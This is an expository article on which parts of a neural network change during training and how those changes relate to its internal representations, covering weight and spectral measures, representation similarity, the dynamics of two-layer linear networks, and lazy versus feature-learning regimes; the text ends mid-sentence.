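# Which parts of a neural network change during training, and how this relates to what it represents

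## What can change in a network, and how change is measured

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple, connected parts. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, example by example, until the function performs a task such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The final strengths rarely mean anything to a person who reads them, so researchers study the effects of training in two ways. They compare the strengths before and after training, and they record the activity that inputs produce inside the network to find which differences between inputs it reflects. A large change in the strengths does not always mean a large change in the activity, so the choice of measure is important.

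### Units, weights and layers

A unit, or neuron, produces one number for each input to the network. It multiplies every number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation. A layer is a group of units that receive the same incoming numbers, and a simple network stacks layers so that the activations of one are the inputs of the next:

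aᵢ = f(Wᵢ aᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ₋₁ is the list of activations from the layer below, Wᵢ is the weight matrix (one row for each receiving unit, one column for each sending unit), bᵢ is the list of biases and f is the fixed function.

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used a small network that classifies CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph enters as 3,072 numbers, passes through three hidden layers of 512 units each, and ends at ten output units, one per class. The network has 2,102,272 weights and 1,546 biases. Its architecture is the number of layers, their widths, which units may connect and what function each unit applies, but not the values of the weights and biases.

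A representation is the pattern of activity that inputs produce in a layer. In practice it is a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. If a photograph of a cat and one of a dog produce identical rows, no later layer in a simple stack can tell them apart, so the differences between rows limit what the rest of the network can do.

### What training alters and what it leaves alone

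Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and gradient descent computes how fast the loss would rise if each weight grew slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with the step size set by the learning rate. Most training uses a small random batch of examples for each step (32 images in the network above), which is called stochastic gradient descent. Many versions add momentum, a running average of past gradients that smooths the weights' path.

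Adam, another widely used algorithm, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and updates the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. It can therefore change a weight whose gradients are always tiny as much as one whose gradients are large. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fixed proportion at each step, so weights drift towards zero unless gradients from the loss counteract the shrinkage.

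These procedures change the weights and biases. In many networks they also change the scales and shifts of normalization layers, which bring activations to a standard mean and spread, then multiply each by a trainable number (the scale) and add another (the shift). The network's layout stays fixed, except in special methods that add or delete connections during training.

Changes in the weights also change other properties of the network. A weight matrix can grow or shrink overall, and its strength can become concentrated in a few directions. A ReLU unit's summed input can become negative for every example in the data. The unit then outputs zero for all of them and its incoming weights receive no gradient, so the network has fewer working units although its architecture is unchanged. Similarly, a connection that the architecture allows transmits almost nothing if its weight is near zero.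 Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in their effective connectivity, the set of connections that appreciably affect the output.

### Why a weight change carries a trace of the data

For a single linear layer, the link between weight changes and training data follows from a few lines of calculus. Let the layer compute y = Wx, and let δᵢ be the rate at which the loss L rises as the output yᵢ rises. This is the error signal, which the algorithm passes backwards from the network's output. Since yᵢ is the sum of Wᵢⱼxⱼ over all j, a small increase ε in Wᵢⱼ raises yᵢ by εxⱼ and affects no other output of the layer. The chain rule then gives

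∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = δᵢ xⱼ

The full table of these products is the outer product δxᵀ, a matrix in which every row is a multiple of the input x. For a batch, the gradient is the sum of one such matrix per example. Adding up all the steps of a training run gives the formula that Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace back to work of the 1960s:

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ

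where W₀ is the starting matrix, xₜ is the t-th input that the layer received in training, and eₜ is the matching error signal times minus the learning rate. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) gives a very small case. Start with an empty matrix of two rows and three columns, and add the outer product of a vector v with the input (0, 1, 0). The second column now holds v, and feeding in (0, 1, 0) returns v.

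After training, the layer's output for a new input x differs from its untrained output by Σₜ eₜ(xₜ·x), so each old error signal contributes in proportion to the overlap between the old input and the new one. Irie and colleagues point out that if x is orthogonal to every input the layer received in training, the learned part contributes nothing and the output is W₀x. The formula also limits the rank of each update, so a batch of 32 images can change a 512-by-512 matrix in at most 32 independent directions.

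In a deep network, the xₜ are the activations of the layer below at each step. These change during training, so the sum mixes representations from different times. The sum also has this exact form only under plain gradient descent. Momentum only reweights the same outer products, and weight decay shrinks the older terms along with W₀. But Adam divides each entry of the update by a different amount, which can produce updates of higher rank whose rows are no longer combinations of the inputs.

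### Measuring change in the weights

The most direct measure is the entry-by-entry difference between the new matrix W₁ and the old matrix W₀. It shows how the changes are distributed and what share of the entries kept exactly the same stored value, though that share depends on number formats and rounding. To compare layers of different sizes, researchers usually divide the magnitude of the change by the magnitude of the old matrix. With the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, this gives ‖W₁ − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖. Cosine similarity treats each matrix as one long vector and measures the angle between the two, ignoring their magnitudes.

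In *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020) tracked a relative measure of this kind, based on absolute values, in three families of image classifier after every pass through the data. Later layers generally changed more than early ones. In ResNet-18, which has four blocks, the last two blocks changed by similar amounts on CIFAR-10, while the last block changed more on the harder, hundred-class CIFAR-100. The researchers suggest that harder tasks rely more on the last layers. This interpretation depends on their stated assumption that weight change is a proxy for learning, which they did not test separately.

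The spectral norm of a matrix is the most that it can stretch any input of length one. If each entry of a 512-by-512 matrix changes by an independent random amount of typical size ε, the Frobenius norm of the change is about 512ε, but its spectral norm is only about 45ε because the effects mostly cancel for any given input. A single outer product with the same Frobenius norm has a spectral norm of 512ε, about eleven times as much, because the whole change acts along one input direction.

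The singular value decomposition separates these directions by writing any matrix as W = U diag(σ) Vᵀ. The matrix takes the part of the input along each column of V, multiplies it by the matching singular value σ, and outputs the result along the matching column of U. Training can strengthen an existing direction, which raises its singular value, or rotate the singular vectors so that the layer responds to different inputs.

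The number of non-zero singular values is the rank, and it is usually too blunt to be useful. A random rectangular matrix has full rank, and *SETOL* (2025), a theoretical work on the spectra of trained layers, holds that well-trained rectangular matrices keep it. Softer counts weigh directions by strength. For a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 the common measures give:

| Measure | Definition | Value |
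|---|---|---|
| Rank | number of non-zero singular values | 4 |
| Spectral norm | largest singular value | 10 |
| Frobenius norm | root of the sum of squared singular values | 10.15 |
| Stable rank | squared Frobenius norm divided by squared spectral norm | 1.03 |
| Effective rank, entropy form | exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), where pₖ is σₖ divided by the sum of all σ | 2.21 |

The last two differ by a factor of two on the same matrix, so an "effective rank" means little without its formula.

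### What randomness alone would produce

A trained matrix still contains much of its random start. To recognize what training added, one needs to know what a purely random matrix looks like, and the Marchenko-Pastur law describes this. For a large matrix with n rows and m columns (n at least m), whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance s², the singular values fill a band with sharp edges at

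s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n (1 + √(m/n))

and their density at a value ν inside the band is proportional to √((ν²max − ν²)(ν² − ν²min)) / ν. In the 512-by-512 layers of the network above, the usual starting rule sets s² to 1/512, which puts the band between 0 and 2. Such a matrix has rank 512 and a stable rank of about 128 before any training.

Thamm and colleagues compared this prediction with the trained network. Most singular values still followed a slightly modified Marchenko-Pastur curve, but a few larger ones fell outside it. In statistical tests, the entries of most singular vectors were likewise indistinguishable from random draws, and only the vectors belonging to the largest singular values differed detectably. In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) tracked how this pattern develops during training. Their histogram matched the law at the start, had an excess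 near the upper edge after 200 batches, and had a clear shoulder of large values beyond the edge after 400.

Researchers disagree about how to describe these outliers. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and related work fit the upper end of the spectrum in modern networks with a power law. Thamm and colleagues applied a more demanding test, the Hill estimator, and found no power law in most of the networks they examined.

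A spectrum can also fit the random law when the network has learned something. Thamm and colleagues give the example of a student network that learns to copy a teacher with random weights. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, its matrices look random too. A spectrum can also hide a weak update. If an update of rank one and strength θ is added to the 512-by-512 matrix above, and is independent of it, an outlier appears at θ + 1/θ only when θ exceeds 1. Researchers who saved the starting weights can detect weaker updates by decomposing the update W₁ − W₀ instead of the final matrix.

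### Measuring representations

Comparing two representations is harder than comparing two weight matrices of the same shape, because unit 7 in one network has no reason to match unit 7 in another. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, avoids the matching. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare how each layer arranges the same inputs relative to one another. One first subtracts each unit's mean activation, then builds for each layer a table of the dot products between all pairs of inputs, and finally takes the cosine of the angle between the two tables. If X and Y are the centred activation tables, the linear version is

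CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

with Frobenius norms throughout. The score runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if one reorders the units, rotates the whole activity pattern or multiplies all of it by one constant, but it changes if one scales the units separately. Kornblith and colleagues wanted it that way. They proved that any score which ignores all invertible linear transformations returns the same value for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are inputs, and so cannot distinguish wide layers at all.

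CKA also has weaknesses. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single input's activity far enough from the others can bring the score between two otherwise identical representations close to zero. This shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to it. They also used optimization to raise or lower CKA scores while barely changing the networks' behaviour. CKA can also miss important changes. They cite earlier experiments in which deleting the weaker directions of a representation reduced the information a classifier could extract from it but barely changed the CKA score.

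Some of the change in a representation during training may have little to do with the task. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, using canonical correlation, an older method for finding matching directions. Many directions were still changing well after performance had levelled off, while those that settled early stayed stable. Morcos and colleagues suggest that the directions that kept changing are noise.

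The effective rank of activations measures how many directions a representation uses. One common form, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions of the activity. It lies between 1 and the number of units. Effective rank depends on both the weights and the data, because a full-rank matrix still produces activity in only a few directions if its inputs occupy only a few.

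Linear probes test which facts can be read from a layer. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations while the network itself stays fixed. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes along ResNet-50, a trained image classifier. The error in predicting an image's class fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent at the raw input to 31 percent at the last block. Such figures need a baseline, because random features can also reduce probe error. In a smaller experiment with an untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, the error already dropped from 8 percent at the input to 2 percent at later layers.

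A flexible probe can also memorize its training labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control for this, which is to train the same probe on randomized labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real property. Even a probe that passes this control shows only that the information is present. In the synthetic tasks of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes performed well above chance at recovering properties that the network did not need, including one that the researchers had assigned as random noise.

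### Two small networks

A network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and one output can illustrate the difference between a network's weights and the function it computes. The first hidden unit has incoming weights (1, 2), the second has (3, −1), and the output is twice the first activation plus the second. The input (1, 1) produces activations 3 and 2, so the output is 8.

Swapping the two hidden units, together with their outgoing weights, makes the activations 2 and 3 and the output weights 1 and 2. The output is still 8, and it is also unchanged for every other input. But the hidden weight matrix has changed by 132 percent in relative Frobenius norm, and its cosine similarity with the original is 0.13. A layer of 512 units has 512 factorial orderings that all give the same outputs.

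Next, suppose we multiply the first unit's incoming weights in the original network by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. The activations for (1, 1) are now 30 and 2, and the output is still 0.2 × 30 + 2 = 8. The output is also unchanged for every other input, because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. The hidden weights have changed by 520 percent, and this time the measures of representation change too. Over the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), CKA between the old and new hidden layers is 0.64, and the participation ratio falls from 1.84 to 1.03. An unrestricted linear probe would perform exactly as before, since its own weights can undo the scaling. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists further symmetries, including one that affects many image classifiers. When batch normalization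 follows a layer, multiplying all of the layer's incoming weights by a positive constant doesn't change the normalized output.

The second network shows the reverse, a small change in weights with a large effect. One ReLU unit has incoming weights (10, −9.9), and the output is 20 times its activation minus 1, with a positive output meaning "yes". The inputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) produce activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and outputs of 1, 3 and 5. Changing the second weight from −9.9 to −10.1 is a relative change of 1.4 percent in the unit's weights, and the cosine similarity between old and new weights is 0.99995. But the unit's weighted sums are now −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3, so the ReLU sets all three activations to zero and every output is −1. All three answers change from yes to no, and the representation no longer distinguishes the inputs. This happens because the two original weights nearly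 cancelled on the inputs that occur in the data.

In networks of ordinary size, too, the distance the weights move is only loosely related to how much the function changes. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured both distances, using the average difference between outputs on the same images to measure change in the function. A given movement in the weights changed the function more early in training than later. Between successive passes through the data, the two distances were negatively correlated for most of the run. Measured from the starting point, they rose together, though the relation between them shifted during training. Three copies with different random starts began far apart in weights and moved further apart, but their functions began almost identical and followed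 nearly the same path through the first stage of learning.

### Correlation and intervention

All the measures so far are observational. A layer may change a lot while a network learns a skill, and a probe may find the relevant information in that layer, even if the skill depends on neither the change nor the information. To test whether the skill depends on them, researchers change the network and see what happens to its behaviour.

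Resetting a layer to its starting weights after training tests whether the network depends on what that layer learned. Freezing the layer from the beginning lets the other layers adapt, so it tests whether the network can learn the task without changing that layer. Pruning sets chosen weights to zero and tests whether the remaining connections are enough. If researchers train only one part and hold the rest at its random starting weights, success shows that changes in that part can be enough, although ordinary training may distribute the changes differently across the network.

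Interventions can confirm or contradict what a correlational measure suggested. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) used accuracy to locate learned information in the spectrum of two small image classifiers. The general rule depended on the largest singular values, while wrong labels that the networks had memorized depended mainly on intermediate ones. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) reports that setting the random-looking bulk of singular values to zero does not harm accuracy. In these experiments, the outliers that Thamm and colleagues had identified statistically also matter for behaviour. By contrast, Belinkov describes an experiment in which the intervention and the observations disagreed. Tamkin and colleagues randomized the weights of particular layers before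 training a language model further on a new task, and the layers that mattered most for this training did not match those from which a probe could best read the answer.

Interventions can also mislead. After a layer is reset, the layers above it receive activity unlike any they received in training, so a collapse in accuracy may partly reflect this mismatch. If two layers each carry enough information for the task, resetting either one alone does no harm, so both look dispensable even though the network needs at least one of them.

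## A two-layer linear network that learns categories

In a linear network with one hidden layer, researchers can calculate the weights and the representations at every moment of training from the data and the starting weights. In most networks, they can only measure how the two change and then test how they are related. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses such a linear network to model how children learn categories. Its units have no ReLU or other nonlinear function, so it computes ŷ = W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training two is different because the gradient for each depends on the other.

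### The items and their modes

The network receives an item as input and learns to output the item's properties. The smallest data set that Saxe and colleagues used has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Each has its own input unit, which is 1 when that item appears and 0 otherwise. All four items share one of the seven properties, only the animals can move, only the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals).

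The data influence training through the input-output correlation matrix Σʸˣ, the sum of yxᵀ over all examples. With one input unit per item, this matrix is the table of properties itself, with seven rows, four columns and a 1 wherever an item has a property. (The original simulation also multiplied it by a constant, which changes the speed of learning but not the order.) The singular value decomposition splits the table into modes:

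Σʸˣ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each mode links a pattern over the items, v, to a pattern over the properties, u. Its singular value s is its strength. For the four items, the patterns and strengths are:

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.65 |
| Animal or plant | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.73 |
| Bird or fish | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
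| Tree or flower | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The animal-plant mode has positive values for moving, flying and swimming, and negative ones for roots, bark and petals. It is stronger than the bird-fish mode because it accounts for more of the table.

### The equation for one mode

Training minimizes half the squared error, summed over the items. If the learning rate is small, the weights change almost continuously:

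τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)

τ dW₂/dt = (Σʸˣ − W₂W₁Σˣ)W₁ᵀ

Here t is the number of passes through the data, τ is one divided by the learning rate, and Σˣ is the sum of xxᵀ over the examples. Because the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong, Σˣ is the identity matrix.

Suppose that the starting weights already match the modes. W₁ then sends each item pattern v to its own direction in the hidden layer with some strength c, and W₂ converts that direction into the property pattern u with some strength d. The modes no longer interact, and each one obeys

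τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)  and  τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

Multiplying the equation for c by c, and the equation for d by d, makes the two right-hand sides equal. The difference c² − d² therefore never changes during training. This is the conserved balance between the layers, and if c and d start equal they stay equal. The strength of the whole mode is a = cd, and the product rule gives τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a). With c = d this becomes

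τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

and its solution from a starting strength a₀ is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The curve is S-shaped. While a is much smaller than s, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and its growth slows toward zero as it approaches s. It reaches half its final value at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1).

### Two modes, with and without a hidden layer

If τ = 1 and two modes with s = 3 and s = 1 both start at strength 0.001, the strong mode reaches half its final strength at t = ln(2999)/6, about 1.33. The weak mode is then at 1.4 percent of its final strength and does not reach half until t = ln(999)/2, about 3.45. The part of the loss that training can remove starts near 5, falls quickly to about 0.5, and stays close to that level until the weak mode grows.

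Starting the two modes at a smaller value delays their rise but doesn't slow it. When they start at 0.000001, they reach half strength at times of about 2.49 and 6.91, but the strong mode still takes only 0.73 to go from 10 to 90 percent. Learning can therefore look like a sudden stage even though the data and the learning rule never change.

A network without a hidden layer has a single weight matrix, and the strength b of each mode follows τ db/dt = s − b. If b starts near zero, then b(t) ≈ s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so every mode reaches half strength at t ≈ τ ln 2, about 0.69τ, regardless of s. In the two-layer network, by contrast, each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, so a mode with almost no strength receives almost no gradient, and a small lead in strength grows exponentially.

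More layers make the differences larger. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) had already derived the equation for any depth. With three weight matrices, it becomes τ da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a). From the same overall starting strength of 0.001, the modes then reach half strength at about 3.14 and 9.15.

### What changes in the weights

In this solution the singular vectors of the weights stay fixed, and only the singular values grow. If A(t) is the diagonal matrix of the mode strengths, the two layers are

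W₁ = R √A Vᵀ  and  W₂ = U √A Rᵀ

where R is any rotation of the hidden layer. Each layer carries the square root of a mode's strength, so a finished mode with s = 3 has a singular value of 1.73 in both. The stable rank of each layer first falls and then rises. In the two-mode example it starts at 2, because both modes are equally weak, drops to about 1.01 at t = 1.5, when almost all the strength is in the strong mode, and ends at 1.33.

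R is arbitrary, so the task does not determine the weights of individual hidden units. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks starting from different small random weights. Within each pair, the two networks' hidden units responded to different mixtures of items, but the dot products between the items' hidden activity were nearly identical.

The network can learn only as many modes as it has hidden units. If it has fewer hidden units than there are modes, it ends up with the strongest ones, as Saxe and colleagues explained in 2013. With two hidden units, the network above would learn the common mode and the animal-plant mode, but would never distinguish a canary from a salmon.

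### Broad categories before fine ones

Apart from the rotation R, an item's hidden representation has one coordinate per mode, equal to √a times the item's entry in v. At the start, the four items are equally close together. With τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001, the animal-plant mode reaches half strength at t = 2.15, when the canary is 0.96 from the oak but only 0.37 from the salmon. The two finer modes reach half strength at t = 3.45. By the end of training, these distances are 1.65 and 1.41, and all four items are clearly separate.

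The order of learning also produces temporary mistakes. The common mode and the animal-plant mode both raise the output "can fly" for the salmon, and only the bird-fish mode lowers it. In this example the output rises to 0.38 near t = 2.6 and then returns to its correct value of zero. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who believe that worms have bones. They also prove that a network without a hidden layer, whose outputs all move steadily towards their final values, never makes such a mistake.

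The hidden representation also affects how the network generalizes. Suppose we teach the network that the canary has a new property by changing only the weights from the hidden layer to that property's output. The output for any other item j is then hⱼ·hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖², where hᵢ is the canary's hidden activity. At t = 2.15 this is 0.92 for the salmon and 0.48 for the oak, and after full training it is 0.37 and 0.14. The network extends new facts widely early in training and only to close relatives later. Studies have found the same pattern in children.

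Saxe and colleagues also proved that this order holds for a class of data generated from a tree, with the items at its tips. Each property starts at the root with a random value of +1 or −1, which flips with a small probability along every branch. Each mode then distinguishes the branches at one level, and modes at higher levels are always stronger. With four items, two levels of branching and a flip probability of 0.1, the correlation is 0.64 between neighbours and 0.41 between distant items. The broad mode is then about 1.5 times as strong as the fine ones.

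But the order comes from the data, not from a general preference for broad categories. If neighbours in the tree have a correlation of −0.4 and distant items have none, the fine modes are about 1.5 times as strong as the broad one, so the network learns them first. Saxe and colleagues use such cases to explain why people often name things at a middle level, such as "bird", more readily than at a broader one, such as "animal".

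Small categories can also disappear in noise. Consider a category of Kₒ items and K_f properties in a table of Nₒ items and N_f properties. A property occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. The network recovers the category only if

[(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f) > 1

The reason is that below the threshold, no singular value stands out from the noise, as with the weak update hidden in a random matrix. When the factor in square brackets is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties is just large enough to emerge from a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties.

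### Unequal and large starting weights

If c and d differ, the conserved difference k = c² − d² enters the equation for the mode:

τ da/dt = √(k² + 4a²) (s − a)

When k is small compared with s, it affects only the earliest growth, and the curve remains S-shaped. When k is much larger than s, the square root hardly changes during training, and every mode approaches its final value at the rate |k|/τ. If k = 10 and the modes start near zero, those with s = 3 and s = 1 both reach half strength at about t = 0.07, so the modes no longer emerge one after another.

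The balance also determines which of many equally good solutions training reaches, as *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows for a network with one weight per layer. If the product cd must be 3, training from a small balanced start ends at c = d = 1.73. Training from c = 2 and d = 0.1 ends at c = 2.37 and d = 1.27, which gives a network that computes the same function.

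Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, solved the full matrix equations for starting weights where W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is a multiple λ of the identity matrix. Their solution still requires uncorrelated inputs and a hidden layer as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers, but the starting weights don't have to match the task's modes. They also proved that a common random initialization approaches this condition in very wide networks.

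In their solution, the task's structure ends up in the layer that starts with smaller weights. For λ = 10, that layer is W₁, where the squared singular values end at 0.83 for the mode with s = 3 and 0.10 for the mode with s = 1, a ratio of more than eight. In W₂ they are nearly equal, ending at 10.8 and 10.1. A negative λ reverses the roles of the layers. When the imbalance is large in either direction, the structure of the larger layer hardly changes, which is a form of lazy training.

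This difference affects how the network generalizes when it learns something new. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, then added a property and trained its weights on one item, with the rest of the network fixed. Balanced networks and those with a large second layer extended the property to other items according to the hierarchy, and the latter generalized better as λ grew. Networks with a large first layer did not extend it this way, because their hidden representation had hardly adapted to the task. The researchers changed only the starting balance, so they intervened directly on the cause of the different representations.

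Two networks that start with large random weights in both layers are not guaranteed to develop the same representation. Saxe and colleagues found that pairs of such networks learned the same function, but the similarities between items differed from one network to the other.

Knowledge already in the weights can also block learning altogether. Suppose a balanced network has learned a mode with strength −s and must now learn +s, so c = −d. The equations give τ d(c + d)/dt = (s − a)(c + d), so c + d stays at zero. Both weights shrink to zero, and the mode's strength never becomes positive. Dominé and colleagues report that rounding errors let simulations escape this point, though very slowly, and that unbalanced networks avoid it.

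The imbalance c² − d² is exactly constant only under the idealized continuous equations. With a learning rate η and an error e = s − cd, one ordinary gradient step multiplies it by 1 − η²e², so it shrinks while the error is large and stops shrinking once the error vanishes. Consistent with this, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports that training with moderate learning rates can end at an unbalanced solution. By contrast, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves, for a broader class of models, that weight decay shrinks the imbalance exponentially to zero.

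### Random starts and learning in steps

Exact solutions for balanced linear networks date back to Kenji Fukumizu's work in 1998. But as *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) points out, ordinary random weights do not satisfy the balance condition. They also do not match the task's modes. Saxe and colleagues used simulations to show that small random weights still produce nearly the same curves, with some delay while the modes compete.

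Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, explain why this happens for one kind of random initialization. One layer starts at zero, and the other is a random matrix with orthogonal columns, each with the same small squared length 2ρ. The singular vectors of the product W₂W₁ first turn towards those of the data, in a time that does not depend on ρ. During this phase, the singular values stay near zero and the loss stays at its initial level. The singular values then grow, largest first. With τ = 1, a mode of strength s emerges at about t = ln(1/ρ)/(2s), which agrees with the half-strength formula above for a starting strength near ρ.

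The directions of the weights can therefore change before the loss falls noticeably. Martin and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 500 inputs. They also showed that the separate steps merge into one continuous process when a very large network has many modes of slightly different strengths.

Between two steps, the network is close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. In the two-mode example, one such point has the strong mode at 3 and the weak mode at zero. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, added the noise from training on random batches. For aligned and balanced weights, they derived a separate stochastic equation for each mode and found that the noise along a mode peaks before the network fully learns it. Learning still happened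 in steps, and experiments without alignment or balance gave qualitatively similar results.

### Correlated inputs and nonlinear units

The derivation still works for correlated inputs if they vary along the same patterns v as the task. When the inputs have variance D along a mode, the equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − Da), so the mode still grows at a rate set by s but ends at s/D. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues found that this condition approximately held for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. In general, though, correlated inputs leave the modes coupled. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the equations for a two-layer network with correlated inputs and notes that they have no closed-form solution at finite times.

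Nonlinear units limit the theory more seriously. The 2013 paper includes a network whose hidden units apply the tanh function, which is almost linear for small inputs and levels off for large ones. On a hierarchical data set with 32 items, the network's modes grew in nearly the order and shape that the formula predicts. Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this agreement probably depends on the task, and that the formula should become less accurate once the units leave their linear range. An earlier nonlinear network, by Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, also separated animals from plants before it separated birds from fish.

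ReLU networks can also learn in steps. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which deep ReLU networks passed through several plateaus. But *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that researchers have proved stepwise learning for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on particular data, but not over the whole course of training in deeper nonlinear networks.

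## The same network at different widths: when weights barely move

The linear networks in the previous section became lazy when one layer started with much larger weights than the other. Making a network wider can have the same effect. In a wide layer, thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output, so a network can learn its task while every weight, and even every hidden unit, stays close to its random starting state. Whether this happens depends on how the starting weights and learning rates vary with width.

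### One task under two scalings

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, trained the same network architecture at widths from 16 to 4,096. It has three weight matrices, ReLU units, no biases, and two hidden layers of n units each, where n is the width. The task was to separate 200 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars, with a target of +1 for one class and −1 for the other. They trained every network for 10,000 steps, using all 200 images at each step, and ran ten trials with different random initial weights and images.

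They trained each network under two sets of rules. The neural tangent parametrization, or tangent scaling, comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks. The maximal update parametrization, usually written μP, is a later scheme that lets hidden layers keep learning at any width. The rules differ in three places:

| Setting | Tangent scaling | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Typical starting weight, first matrix | √(2/3072) | √(2/3072) |
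| Typical starting weight, middle matrix | √(2/n) | √(2/n) |
| Typical starting weight, output matrix | √(2/n) | √2/n |
| Learning rate, first matrix | 0.1/3072 | 0.1n/3072 |
| Learning rate, middle matrix | 0.1/n | 0.1 |
| Learning rate, output matrix | 0.1/n | 0.1/n |

At width 4,096, μP starts the output weights 64 times smaller than the tangent scaling does. The error signals that reach the middle matrix are therefore also 64 times smaller, but the matrix's learning rate is 4,096 times larger, so its first update is about 64 times as large.

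Both groups of networks fitted the training images almost perfectly, but their hidden layers changed by very different amounts. Under μP, the second hidden layer's features (its summed inputs, before the ReLU) changed by roughly the same relative amount at every width. Under the tangent scaling, their relative change fell in proportion to 1/√n, a sixteenfold drop between the narrowest and the widest network. The middle matrix's relative change followed the same two patterns when measured in spectral norm. When measured in Frobenius norm, it fell with width even under μP, where the features changed substantially.

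Yang and colleagues also measured alignment, the size of the output divided by the largest output that weights and activity of the same lengths could produce. Alignment started near 1/√n under both scalings. It grew to a value independent of width under μP but stayed near 1/√n under the tangent scaling.

A rough calculation explains these results. The output is the sum of n hidden activations, each multiplied by an output weight. Under the tangent scaling, each output weight is typically about 1/√n. If every activation changes by only 1/√n, with the same sign as its output weight, the output rises by about n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1. Under μP, the output weights are about 1/n, so each activation has to change by about 1 to have the same effect.

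The researchers varied only the starting sizes and the learning rates, so these caused the difference in the features. The experiment also shows that a network can fit 200 images without its features changing much. The researchers did not compare the two groups on new images.

### The neural tangent kernel

When features hardly change, one can predict what the network will learn without training it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed how. For a network with output f and weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the neural tangent kernel of two inputs is

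Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

This number measures how much a training step that raises the output for x′ also raises the output for x. With a squared-error loss and a very small learning rate, the output for any input changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the training inputs and targets. The equation holds for any network, but Θ usually changes as the weights do. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit of the tangent scaling, Θ is the same for every random start and stays constant throughout training. The final output is then

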